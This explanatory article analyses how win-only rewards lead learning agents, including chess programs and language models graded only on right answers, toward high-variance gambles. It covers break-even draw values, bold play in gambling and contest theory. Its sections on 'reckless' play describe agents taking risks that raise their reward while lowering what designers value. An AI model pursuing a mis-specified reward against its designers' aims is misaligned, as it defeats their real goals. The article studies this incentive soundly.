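# How win-only rewards push learning agents toward high-variance strategies

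## What a win-only reward is

A win-only reward gives a learning agent one score for a win and a single lower score for every other result. For example, a programmer might train a chess program by giving it 1 for each win and 0 for each draw or loss. Suppose the program reaches a position with two reasonable-looking plans. It can trade pieces into a level endgame, which will very probably end in a draw, or it can sacrifice a piece for an unsound attack, one that wins if the defender slips but fails against good defence. The invented figures below compare these plans under two ways of scoring.

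| Plan | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected win-only reward | Expected tournament points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level endgame | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Unsound attack | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In a tournament, where a draw earns half a point, the attack has half the expected score of the endgame. Under the win-only reward, its expected reward is four times the endgame's. The extra losses don't reduce the program's reward, because the draws they replace also earned nothing. The same reasoning applies to a racing drone rewarded only for finishing first and to a language model whose graders give credit only for right answers.

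### Reward, policy and self-play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Whatever the agent interacts with (here the board and the opponent) is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a move, and at some point the environment returns a reward. Nobody tells the agent which move was right. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, so that actions that tend to lead to high reward become more likely. In chess the reward usually arrives only when the game ends, so the training method has to estimate from many games which moves contributed to the result.

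A single game is a poor guide to a policy, since the same policy can win on Monday and lose on Tuesday. The standard goal is therefore the expected reward: the average over all the games that the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw b, then

expected reward = P(win) + b × P(draw).

The number b is the draw value. Tournament chess sets it to 1/2. Win-only scoring sets it to 0, so the expected reward is the probability of winning.

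Many game programs learn by self-play, in which the agent plays both sides. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017). It is given only the rules and starts by playing randomly. For each position, a neural network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the expected result, and a search procedure uses both to pick a move. After the game, training adjusts the estimate towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the search's choices. The updated network then plays itself again.

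AlphaZero scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This is equivalent to scoring them as 1, 1/2 and 0, because rescaling the results in this way never changes which policy scores higher. The earlier program AlphaGo Zero instead maximised the probability of winning. This did no harm in Go because, as Silver and colleagues point out, every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess games can also be drawn, and many believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. When AlphaZero played 100 games against the strong conventional program Stockfish, it drew 72 and lost none. A win-only reward would have scored those draws the same as losses.

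Lowering b to 0 also changes the incentives in self-play. When b is 1/2, the two sides' rewards always add up to 1, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. If b is 0 instead, the rewards add up to 1 in a decisive game but 0 in a draw, so both copies of the agent get more reward on average when fewer games are drawn.

The value of a draw is often a number that someone has to choose and write into a program. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), language models write chess engines and revise them between rounds of play. A draw earns half a point, but a game that reaches 300 moves, counting each side's moves separately, earns nothing. After one of its games reached the limit, Claude Fable 5 rewrote its engine to raise the value of a draw as the limit approached, from about half a pawn's worth of advantage to nine pawns. This value guides the engine's search and is not a training reward,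 but it likewise sets how much chance of winning the engine will give up for a safe half point.

### Where the appetite for risk comes from

An agent that maximises expected reward is risk-neutral in reward. It ranks a certain 0.5 and a coin flip between 0 and 1 equally, because their averages are equal. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes picking the option with the highest expected reward as the risk-neutral rule, and notes that reinforcement learning follows it. So the chess program in the opening example has no built-in preference for risk. It attacks only because the programmer gave a draw and a loss the same reward before learning started.

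One might hope to cure this with a more cautious learner. Economists model caution by applying a utility function to the reward, one that rises more and more slowly, so that the second unit of reward adds less than the first. This makes no difference here. A win-only reward takes only two values, and whatever utilities u(1) and u(0) they receive, the expected utility is

u(0) + P(win) × [u(1) − u(0)],

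which rises with the probability of winning as long as a win has the higher utility. Every such learner, timid or bold, picks the attack. (In some problems the designer must also decide whether to apply the utility function to each reward as it arrives or to the whole outcome of an episode, a distinction that *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) draws with risk in mind. In a game that pays once, at the end, the two come to the same thing.)

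Subtracting a multiple of the reward's variance from its expected value, one of the risk-sensitive criteria listed in *R2L* (Farhi, 2025), changes the ranking. A reward of 0 or 1 with winning probability p has variance p(1 − p). With a multiplier of 2, the endgame scores 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045 and the attack scores 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12, so the program now prefers the endgame. But resigning immediately gives a certain reward of 0, which beats both. Because the reward is the same for a draw and a loss, no risk-sensitive criterion based on it can distinguish them.

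*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) discusses a milder version of the same problem. AlphaZero's reward treats all wins alike, regardless of speed or margin. Once a win looks assured, the program often makes moves that a human player would find plainly inferior, because they don't change the reward. Occasionally it loses its lead this way and fails to win. A win-only reward also treats draws and losses alike.

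Whether a pass-or-fail reward encourages gambling depends on whether the safe option's likely result meets the threshold. Farhi trains agents to maximise the probability that their total return clears a threshold, with the aim of making them reliable. The example is a traveller who wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget and cares less about the average journey time. A win-only reward has the same form, with the threshold set at a win. If the threshold is lowered so that a draw also passes, the endgame succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 30% for the attack.

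### Safe outcomes and spread

A safe outcome is a result short of a win that avoids the harm of a loss. In chess, the obvious example is a draw. For a language model, it might be an abstention (saying that it does not know), and for an agent working on a software task, it might be an honest report that the task failed. What counts as safe depends on what the designer cares about, so the same result can be safe in one setting and useless in another.

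A high-variance strategy has widely spread results, with more wins and losses and fewer results in between. Here, the spread is measured using the scores the designer would give those results. In tournament points, the endgame in the table has a variance of 0.025, and the attack has a variance of about 0.16. The attack also has a lower average, so the comparison mixes greater risk with worse play.

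To isolate the risk, economists use the mean-preserving spread, a change that widens the range of results without changing their average. The idea goes back to *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970), which proves that three definitions of "more variable" are equivalent for uncertain quantities with the same mean. Under the first, the more variable quantity is the original plus noise that averages zero whatever the original value was. Under the second, it is the original with probability moved from the middle of the distribution out to both tails while the mean stays fixed. Under the third, it is a quantity that every risk-averse person would like less than the original. Higher variance, the usual textbook measure, is not equivalent to these, because some risk-averse people may prefer the higher-variance of two gambles with the same mean.

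This last complication disappears in a game with three results. If the average tournament score is fixed at m, only the share of draws, d, can vary. The variance of the score is then m(1 − m) − d/4, so fewer draws mean more spread, by either definition. The probability of winning is m − d/2. If an agent exchanges ten draws in every hundred games for five wins and five losses, its average tournament score stays the same while its win-only reward rises by 0.05. This is the clearest case of win-only scoring rewarding variance. The unsound attack also lowers the average tournament score. How much of that score an agent can give up and still increase its reward depends on the break-even draw value, at which the safe and the risky plan earn the same expected reward.

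### Spread, randomness and exploration

People often use "risky", "random" and "exploratory" as if they meant the same thing. In a learning agent they come apart.

The spread of an agent's results is separate from the randomness in its choice of actions. A program that plays the same sacrifice whenever it can makes no random choices, but its results swing between wins and losses because its opponents defend well on some days and badly on others. A program that tosses a coin between two dead-drawn endgames chooses at random and draws every game. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) notes that when the agent can see the full situation, as in chess, some policy without any random choice is always among the best. A reward can therefore favour high-variance play without favouring random play.

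How randomly an agent chooses its actions affects how much its results vary. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) splits the variance of an agent's total reward into a part from the environment and a part from the policy's own random choices. In chess self-play, *Search-contempt* (2025) shows that changing the "temperature", which controls how randomly the program picks among its candidate moves, changes the mix of wins, draws and losses. A rise in decisive games during training may therefore be due only to the temperature setting.

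Exploration means trying actions to learn what they lead to. AlphaZero adds noise to its move probabilities during training so that it looks at moves it would otherwise neglect. Agents often explore by choosing at random, but they don't always learn anything from it. *Action-Space Entropy Regularization in Bayesian Markowitz* (2026) considers an investor whose trades have no effect on what it observes. A bonus for randomness makes the investor vary its position, but the investor learns nothing about the market's unknown parameter by doing so.

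A preference for varied results is also different from exploration. In one problem in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), the agent can inspect its surroundings or keep a randomly changing display running. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours the display, and over any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. More data can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but chance remains however much the agent knows. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) calls separating the two key for effective exploration. The unsound attack can go on producing wild results long after the program has learned exactly how often it works, and by then the program is exploiting what it knows rather than exploring.

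### When risk is reckless

Reckless play here means taking risks that raise the agent's reward but reduce what the designer values. If the designer of the chess program wants tournament points, the unsound attack is reckless because it raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.20 while lowering the designer's expected points from 0.50 to 0.25. If a half-trained program launches an attack that wins less often than the endgame, it has made a mistake that more training on the same reward should remove, whereas that training makes recklessness worse, or at least more consistent.

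If the same position arises in the last round, where only a win takes the title and the player's team cares about nothing else, a draw is worth no more to the team than a loss. A draw value of 0 then describes its interests correctly. The attack still loses 70% of the time, but it makes the team four times as likely to take the title, which is a good reason to sacrifice the piece. This high-variance choice is sensible even though it often fails, and human players and coaches regularly make choices like it.

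A count of losses therefore can't show by itself that an agent is reckless. That also depends on how much the people who set the task valued a safe outcome, which they may never have written down. A designer who would happily accept a draw may still give it zero reward, simply because a win is easy to check. Conversely, an agent that receives more reward for a draw than its designer thinks a draw is worth will play too safely.

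### Two separate questions

Whether a win-only reward encourages risk depends on the available strategies as well as the value of a draw. The incentive to gamble appears only where some riskier plan wins more often than the safe one. If the quiet endgame also offered the best chance of winning, a win-only reward would favour the endgame.

The true average rewards don't settle whether a trained agent will learn to take risks, because a learning algorithm can only estimate them from samples. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) demonstrates this with two levers. One always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. Their averages are equal, so an algorithm that is risk-neutral by the paper's definition would pull each equally often in the long run. The paper studies ε-greedy, a very common method that usually picks the action with the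 best average so far and occasionally picks at random. It ends up on the safe lever with probability approaching one. After a run of bad luck, the risky lever's estimated average is low, so the algorithm rarely tries it again and the misleading estimate persists. This can happen for a while even when the risky lever's true average is strictly better.

The two-lever example is much simpler than chess, and other training methods may have the opposite bias. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) compares three ways of training language models and finds that GRPO is risk-neutral, while DPO and the paper's own method are risk-seeking to a limited degree. So an agent can fail to learn an attack that a win-only reward favours, perhaps because it lost the first few times it tried the attack. A trained agent that does gamble may have learned to do so mainly from its training method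 or from weak opponents, rather than from the reward.

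## When risk raises the chance of winning

### The break-even draw value

Whatever an algorithm manages to learn, the reward itself favours one strategy over another, and a little algebra shows which. Suppose a safe strategy wins with probability w_safe and draws with probability d_safe, while a risky one wins more often and draws less often. Each has an expected reward of w + b·d, so the two earn the same when

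w_safe + b·d_safe = w_risky + b·d_risky,

and solving for b gives the break-even draw value:

b* = (w_risky − w_safe) / (d_safe − d_risky).

If a draw pays more than b*, the safe strategy earns more. If it pays less, the risky one does.

Suppose a safe strategy wins 20% of its games, draws 70% and loses 10%, while a risky one wins 35%, draws 10% and loses 55%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the two strategies have the same expected reward when a draw is worth b* = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25.

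| Draw value b | Safe strategy earns | Risky strategy earns | Reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (win-only) | 0.20 | 0.35 | Risky |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Neither |
| 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.38 | Safe |
| 1/2 (tournament chess) | 0.55 | 0.40 | Safe |

The value 1/3 is the one that football leagues use when they give three points for a win and one for a draw.

The value b* is also the share of abandoned draws that turn into wins. Over a hundred games, the risky strategy replaces 60 draws with 15 wins and 45 losses, so b* is 15/60, or 1/4. If exactly half the abandoned draws became wins, the change would be a mean-preserving spread of the tournament score, and b* would be 1/2. When draws earn no reward, any share above zero favors the risky strategy, so an agent with a win-only reward would swap 60 draws for 1 win and 59 losses. For the chess program choosing between a level endgame and an unsound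 attack, b* is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, so rewarding a draw at a fifth of the value of a win would have led it to choose the endgame.

Suppose the designer values a draw at B, but the agent's reward for one is only b. The agent then gambles against the designer's interests whenever b* lies between b and B. If b is 0 and B is 1/2, these gambles are the risky strategies that turn some, but fewer than half, of the draws they give up into wins. If the reward for a draw is too high, so that b is above B, the agent avoids gambles it ought to take whenever b* lies between the two.

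### Clearing a threshold

The formula takes the win and draw rates as given. To see where a riskier strategy might find extra wins, suppose that the agent's performance follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that the agent wins if its performance exceeds a threshold T. Its chance of winning is

Φ((μ − T)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. So the chance depends only on how far the average lies from the threshold, measured in units of the spread.

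If the average is one unit below the threshold, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of winning from 0.16 to 0.31. If the average is one unit above, the same doubling cuts the chance from 0.84 to 0.69. More spread pulls the chance towards one half from either side, which helps an agent that expects to fall short and hurts one that expects to succeed. **A win-only agent that is ahead should therefore play safe.**

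An agent that is behind will also accept a lower average in exchange for a larger spread. If its average is one unit below the threshold and its spread is 1, doubling the spread raises its chance of winning as long as the average drops by less than one more unit. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) works out this trade-off for several sports by maximising the average lead divided by the spread of the lead. A basketball team that makes half its two-point shots and a third of its three-pointers averages one point per shot with either, but the three-pointers have twice the variance, so the team should shoot threes when it expects to lose and twos when it expects to win.

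The riskier shot usually lowers the expected score. In another of Skinner's examples, the team makes only 30% of its three-pointers, so switching to them from two-pointers lowers its expected score by 10% and raises the variance by 90%. Its opponent makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession it has left, or roughly eight points with 20 possessions to go. This rule closely matches an exact calculation when more than about ten possessions remain. Both examples assume that a shot works equally well however often the team tries it. Because defenders adapt, a mixture of shots is usually best.

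A favourite can instead gain by giving up points on average to reduce variance. A leading team sometimes deliberately fouls a weak free-throw shooter, a tactic called Hack-a-Shaq, so that the opponent takes free throws worth one point each instead of a shot worth two. Skinner considers an opponent that makes 50% of its two-pointers and 55% of its free throws. Fouling raises the opponent's expected points per possession from 1.0 to 1.1 but halves the variance, which improves the leader's chance of winning when it has a comfortable lead and little time is left.

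Variance matters less when more of the contest remains. The expected score gap between two teams grows in proportion to the number of possessions, while the spread around it grows only with the square root of that number. In Skinner's model, a team that makes 50% of its two-pointers against an opponent that makes 55% wins about 38% of the time over 20 possessions each, but only about 24% over 100. An underdog therefore also gains by shortening the game. Over a very long game, the best policy is close to the one with the highest average score, whatever its variance.

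### Adding draws

Measuring the value of a draw requires a threshold model with three outcomes, so let μ now be the agent's average margin over its opponent. The agent wins a game if its margin exceeds 1, loses if it falls below −1 and draws in between. The table shows the effect of doubling the spread of the margin from 1 to 2.

| Average margin | Win / draw / loss, spread 1 | Win / draw / loss, spread 2 | b* |
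|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7% / 62% / 31% | 23% / 37% / 40% | 0.63 |
| 0 | 16% / 68% / 16% | 31% / 38% / 31% | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 31% / 62% / 7% | 40% / 37% / 23% | 0.37 |
| +1 | 50% / 48% / 2% | 50% / 34% / 16% | 0 |
| +2 | 84% / 16% / 0.1% | 69% / 24% / 7% | None: the narrow spread is better at every b from 0 to 1 |

The row for +0.5 shows the harm a win-only reward can do. This agent is better than its opponent, but its average is still below what it needs for a win, so a wider spread helps it win more often. Doubling the spread raises its wins from 31% to 40%, but it also more than triples its losses and lowers its average tournament score from 0.62 to 0.59. At +1, doubling the spread doesn't change the win rate, although it brings about seven times as many losses. A win-only reward favors caution only when the agent's average is above what it needs for a win.

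The weaker side, at −0.5, gains from a wider spread of outcomes even when a draw is worth half a win. Underdogs will therefore still gamble if a designer rewards draws at their full tournament value.

Between equal sides the arithmetic is simpler. If an agent wins as often as it loses, its draw rate is 1 − 2w, and its expected reward is

w + b(1 − 2w) = w(1 − 2b) + b.

Extra spread that adds wins and losses in equal numbers raises the winning probability w. It raises the reward exactly when a draw is worth less than half a win (b < 1/2). At b = 1/2 spread doesn't change the reward, and above 1/2 it lowers it. At b = 1/3 the reward rises by a third of the increase in w, and at b = 0 it rises by the full increase.

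The break-even value of 1/2 assumes that the extra risk is symmetric. If it brings more losses than wins, as an unsound sacrifice does, the break-even value drops below 1/2. The calculation also holds the opponent's strategy fixed, but in many contests several rivals choose their risk at once.

### Playing to the score

In most games an agent doesn't choose its level of risk once and for all. It can attack for a while, look at the score and then change its mind. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, study this with a much simplified model of robot soccer that lasts 120 time steps. At each step the team picks one of three plays:

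| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% |

Always playing balanced gives a team the best average goal difference. The offensive play loses an average of a quarter of a goal per step, and the defensive play loses slightly. But McMillen and Veloso reward the team only for the final result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and they find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Under this policy, the team attacks when it is behind and defends when it is ahead, but early in the game it does so only at large score differences, and later at smaller ones. Always playing balanced wins 44.2% of games and loses 44.2%, while the best policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15%.

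McMillen and Veloso's reward counts a tie as half a win, so the threshold alone is enough to produce some gambles that look bad. A win-only reward changes when the agent gambles. With one step left and the score level, the balanced play wins 5% of the time and ties 90%, while the offensive play wins 25% and ties 25%. The two plays are equally good if a tie is worth 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31, of a win. McMillen and Veloso's reward therefore favours the balanced play, while a win-only reward, which gives ties no value, favours the offensive play.

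If the team is one goal up with one step left, both rewards favour defence. The win-only team has more reason to defend, because conceding would lose it the whole reward instead of half. If the team is one goal down, the ordinary reward favours attacking for a tie, but the win-only team can no longer earn any reward and might do anything.

Choosing when to take risks can matter more than skill. Atanasov's lecture in *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm* describes a two-game chess match with a tie-break if the match is level. The player can play timidly, which leads to a draw or a loss, or boldly, which leads to a win or a loss. The chance of winning a bold game is smaller than the chance of drawing a timid one, and the player's chance of winning the tie-break is the same as in a bold game. The best policy is to play timidly when ahead and boldly otherwise.

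Suppose timid play draws 90% of the time and bold play wins 45% of the time. Each style scores an average of 0.45 points per game, so the player is weaker than the opponent with either one. Playing boldly throughout wins the match 43% of the time, while playing boldly until ahead and then timidly wins it 54% of the time. A draw when ahead wins the match, so draws are useful even to a player who cares only about winning the match.

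Go programs offer some evidence that agents learn to play safe when ahead. Programs descended from AlphaGo, which learn only from wins and losses, are known for giving up points in the endgame. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a 9×9 board to maximise its winning margin instead. In level positions it repeatedly overreached for a larger margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost. It lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur, despite having a clear advantage in several. It also seemed unable to sacrifice a few stones for a better result. The program was much weaker overall than a comparable one trained on wins and losses, so some of those defeats may reflect poor play. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that rewarding only wins always makes an agent take more risks. In a game without draws, rewarding the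 margin gave the agent a reason to keep taking risks after it had done enough to win.

### Bold play against bad odds

Gambling theory has an older and more extreme version of the same problem. A gambler has $25 and needs $100. She can bet any amount up to what she has at even money, and she wins each bet with probability 0.4. She stops when she reaches $100 or has nothing left, and only reaching $100 counts as success. Should she make small bets or large ones?

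The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that, when each bet is unfavourable, she can do no better than bold play: always stake everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, works through the result and compares it with timid play, in which every bet is one unit. Bold play takes the gambler from 25 to 50 and from 50 to 100, so it succeeds if she wins twice in a row, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For unit bets, the chance is

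(1.5²⁵ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰⁰ − 1),

where 1.5 is the ratio of the losing probability to the winning one. This comes to about 6 in 100 trillion. The same formula, with the money counted in larger units, covers stakes in between.

| Stake | Chance of turning 25 into 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 unit each time | About 6 in 100 trillion |
| 5 units each time | 0.002 |
| 25 units each time | 0.12 |
| Bold play | 0.16 |

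Bold play gives the gambler a better chance because the casino takes, on average, a fifth of everything she stakes, and she stakes less this way. She bets 25 and then, if she wins, another 50, so she stakes 45 on average. The casino takes a fifth of that, or 9, leaving her with 16 on average. Since she always ends with either 0 or 100, her chance of success is 16%. With unit bets, she stakes about 125 units in total and loses practically all of her original 25.

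To check that bold play is the best policy, Siegrist asks whether the gambler could do better by changing one bet and then playing boldly. If she stakes 15 first, for example, her chance of winning drops to about 0.135. Siegrist proves that no such change helps from any starting amount, which implies that no other strategy can beat bold play.

Bold play is optimal, but so are some other strategies. With 60 units, bold play stakes 40. An equally good alternative stakes only 10 and tries to reach 100 before falling to 50. If it does fall to 50, it stakes everything on a single bet. So an agent that makes a small bet may still be following a policy that is as likely to succeed as bold play.

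If the gambler could leave with her 25 units, she should do so if they are worth more to her than 0.16 of the prize, the break-even value. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount would value them at a quarter of the prize and leave. Someone who needs the full 100 for a debt due tonight, and has no use for less, should bet everything. A win-only reward likewise treats anything less than a win as worthless, even if the agent's designer would see some value in it.

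When bets favour the gambler, the advice reverses. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, credits Sheldon Ross with showing that betting one unit at a time is best if each bet wins more than half the time and stakes must be whole units. At a winning probability of 0.6, unit bets turn 25 units into 100 more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 36% for bold play. When bets are fair, both strategies succeed 25% of the time. Small bets help a gambler with an advantage because the outcome depends on the average of many bets rather than on luck in a few large ones.

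A deadline can force even a favoured player to bet boldly. Unit bets at those favourable odds take an average of about 375 rounds to finish. If only two rounds remain, the gambler must stake everything twice to have any chance of winning. Moderate haste lowers that chance only slightly. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) gives an example in which the gambler starts with 100 units, aims for 200 and has the same 0.6 chance of winning each bet. Staking a tenth of the current money and switching to bold play at 160 succeeds 99.987% of the time and takes about 44 rounds, compared with about 500 for unit bets.

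An agent facing bad odds can sometimes improve its chance of winning by taking less than the biggest risk available. Schweinsberg shows this for a gambler who faces a limit on each stake. Suppose the limit is 30, and she has 49 and needs 100. If she stakes 30 and loses, she has 19, and three wins in a row take her only to 98. If she stakes 29 and loses, she has 20, and three wins in a row take her to 100. When wins are rare enough, needing one fewer win after a loss helps her more than staking the extra unit on the first bet.

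In *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) treat the unlimited version as a reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. Bold play remains an optimal policy even if the agent discounts later rewards. But the best achievable chance of success, plotted against the money in hand, is a jagged fractal curve that a standard neural network can't reproduce exactly. An agent trained on this reward may therefore only approximate the best gamble.

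### Draws and zero-sum rewards

The gambler plays against fixed odds, but in a two-player game, changing the value of a draw also changes how much the players' interests conflict. A game is in effect zero-sum when the two sides' rewards have the same total after every result. The rewards for a win and a loss add up to 1, so the two sides' rewards for a draw must also add up to 1 for the game to be in effect zero-sum.

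If a win is worth one point, the game is constant-sum when a draw gives each side half a point, but not when it gives both sides zero. Win-only self-play therefore gives both copies of an agent a reason to avoid draws, and a side that can no longer win has no reason to play for one. This could make unsound attacks look better in self-play than they are, because the defender gains nothing by holding out for a draw. Football's three-point rule has a milder form of this effect, since a draw gives the two teams two points in total and a win gives three. *Changing rewards in contests* describes the rule's introduction as a move from a zero-sum to a non-zero-sum reward.

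A designer can make draws worthless to one player and keep the game zero-sum by counting them as wins for the other. Armageddon chess, a tie-break format, does this by counting a draw as a win for Black, so a draw is worth 0 to White and 1 to Black. White has the same incentives as under a win-only reward, but Black has a strong reason to defend because anything except a loss earns Black the full reward.

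The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a setting for how much a draw is worth. Lc0 (2023) describes a single draw-score parameter, applied from White's perspective, where 0 means normal chess scoring and −1 means Armageddon, in which a draw counts as a loss for White. The engine scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a setting of −0.5 would make a draw worth a quarter of a win to White and three-quarters to Black.

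*GameSmith* (2026) trains language models by self-play on automatically generated games. It uses the usual zero-sum convention, in which both players receive 0 for a draw. Because a loss is negative, a draw is worth half a win, as it is with AlphaZero's rewards.

*GameSmith* also warns that self-play may settle into draws and stop producing anything to learn from, as happens in noughts and crosses once both sides play well. Making draws worthless to both players wouldn't fix this by itself, because if every game the agent tries ends in a draw, every game gets the same reward, whatever its value. *GameSmith* instead selects the games, requiring at least 25% of the test games between two score-maximising programs to end in a win for one side.

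## How contest prizes shape risk-taking

In a winner-take-all contest, every place below first earns the same, so each contestant faces a win-only reward. The threshold model in the previous section used a fixed mark to beat. In a contest, the mark is the best performance among the rivals, who are choosing their own risks at the same time. Economists have studied such contests since the early 1980s, mostly to understand pay and promotion, and have worked out how risk-taking changes when lower places also earn something.

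### Effort and luck in a tournament

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced the rank-order tournament in 1981 as a model of how firms pay people. In its simplest form, two workers compete for a fixed prize, such as a promotion, and whoever produces more gets it. The employer sees only output, which is the worker's effort plus some luck. Each worker raises her effort until

prize × gain in the chance of winning per unit of effort = cost of the next unit of effort.

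The more luck varies, the less an extra unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that unit adds about 0.28/σ to the chance of winning when the two workers are level. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and an effort of e costs e²/2, so that the next unit costs about e. Both workers then choose an effort of about 2.8 when σ is 10, but only about 1.4 when σ is 20.

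Lazear and Rosen took the amount of luck as given. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets contestants choose it along with their effort, and finds that the only equilibrium, where no contestant can gain by changing strategy alone, has excessive risk and little effort. This may seem odd, since two equal workers each win half the time however much luck is involved. The figures below continue the invented example from one worker's point of view.

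| Her spread | Rival's spread | Her effort | Rival's effort | Her chance of winning | Her expected prize minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 50% | 46.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 48% | 46.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% | 49.0 |

A worker who doubles the spread of her output can work less hard, because lowering her average now reduces her chance of winning by less. Her chance of winning falls by about two percentage points, but the effort she saves is worth more to her than that. Her rival can do the same. Once both have doubled their spread, each is better off than at the start, and the employer gets half as much output on average. The same incentive exists at a spread of 20, so if extra risk carries no penalty, both workers keep increasing their spread to the maximum possible.

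Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output. An employer might, for example, announce a target and reward whoever comes closest. Workers with extreme results in either direction would lose, as would a lazy worker who fell short of the target. Hvide shows that low risk and high effort can be an equilibrium under such a scheme. The drawback is that a worker with a brilliant result also loses, and Hvide suggests that the model may help explain puzzling workplace norms that promote mediocrity.

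People don't gamble as consistently as the theory predicts. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) describes a laboratory test by Petra Nieken (2010) in which pairs of contestants chose a low or a high variance and then chose their effort. Those who chose the high variance did work less, but about half of the contestants had still not settled on the high variance after 27 rounds.

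Contestants may also misjudge their own chances. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that overconfident contestants may take less risk than rational ones, and may then work harder. The threshold model suggests one reason, which is that someone who believes she is ahead expects to gain less from variance.

### The one-half rule

With more than two contestants, the share who win matters. Anil Gaba, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler (2004) studied contests in which all winners receive the same prize and contestants choose among symmetric distributions with the same average. According to *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024), they found that contestants take as much risk as they can if fewer than half of them win, and none if more than half win.

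In the threshold model, contestants take maximum risk when winners are a minority, because an average performance then falls short. An average performance is good enough when winners are a majority. A single prize therefore always leads to maximum risk when there are three or more contestants. In a field of ten, replacing one prize with four equal ones would not change how much risk contestants take, because the winners would still be a minority.

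The rule depends on the gambles being symmetric. Suppose seven out of ten contestants win, everyone plays safe and scores exactly 10, and the organiser breaks ties at random. Each contestant then wins 70% of the time. A contestant who switches to an even gamble between 9 and 11 wins only half the time. But if she can choose a gamble that gives her 11 with probability 10/11 and 0 with probability 1/11, she still averages 10 and wins 91% of the time, so everyone playing safe can't be an equilibrium.

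This gamble is negatively skewed, meaning it usually brings a small gain but occasionally a large loss. A contestant competing for a single prize wants a positively skewed gamble, with many poor results and an occasional very high one. Fang and colleagues find that when skewed gambles are available, contestants always take some risk but never the maximum. Contestants then prefer positive skew when fewer than half of them can win, and negative skew when more than half can.

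### When contestants can choose any gamble

In Fang and colleagues' model, n contestants have the same average performance, μ. Each can choose, without penalty, any distribution of performance that has this average and never falls below zero. The prizes run from v₁ for last place to vₙ for first.

In equilibrium, a contestant's expected prize must rise linearly with her performance, from v₁ at zero to vₙ at the highest level anyone attempts. If the line bent upwards somewhere, contestants would gain by gambling between performance levels on either side of the bend. If it bent downwards, they would gain by playing safer there, and their rivals would then have a reason to aim slightly higher.

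The number of rivals a contestant beats determines her prize. Let Q(p) be the performance that any one contestant falls short of with probability p. Someone who performs at Q(p) beats each rival with probability p, so the binomial formula gives her chance of beating exactly i of them. Setting her expected prize equal to the straight line gives

Q(p) = (nμ/V) × Σ (vᵢ₊₁ − v₁) × C(n−1, i) × pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ⁱ,

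where the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1, C(n−1, i) counts the ways of choosing i rivals from n − 1, and V is the total prize money in excess of what everyone would get for coming last.

For three contestants with a single prize, only the term for beating both rivals remains, so Q(p) = 3μp². The variance is the average of Q(p)² over p from 0 to 1, minus μ², which gives 1.8μ² − μ² = 0.8μ². The same method gives the other rows.

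| Prizes for last, second and first | Q(p) | Highest performance | Chance of performing below μ/2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (only the winner) | 3μp² | 3μ | 41% | 0.8μ² |
| 0, 1, 2 (evenly spaced) | 2μp | 2μ | 25% | 0.33μ² |
| 0, 1, 1 (all but the last) | 1.5μ(2p − p²) | 1.5μ | 18% | 0.2μ² |

In a contest among three, paying only the winner produces four times the variance of paying everyone but the last. The contestants gain nothing from this as a group, because each still receives a third of the prize money on average, as if all three had played safe.

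With a single prize, contestants take even more risk as their number grows. For n contestants, the variance is μ²(n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 0.33μ² for two contestants and about 4.3μ² for ten.

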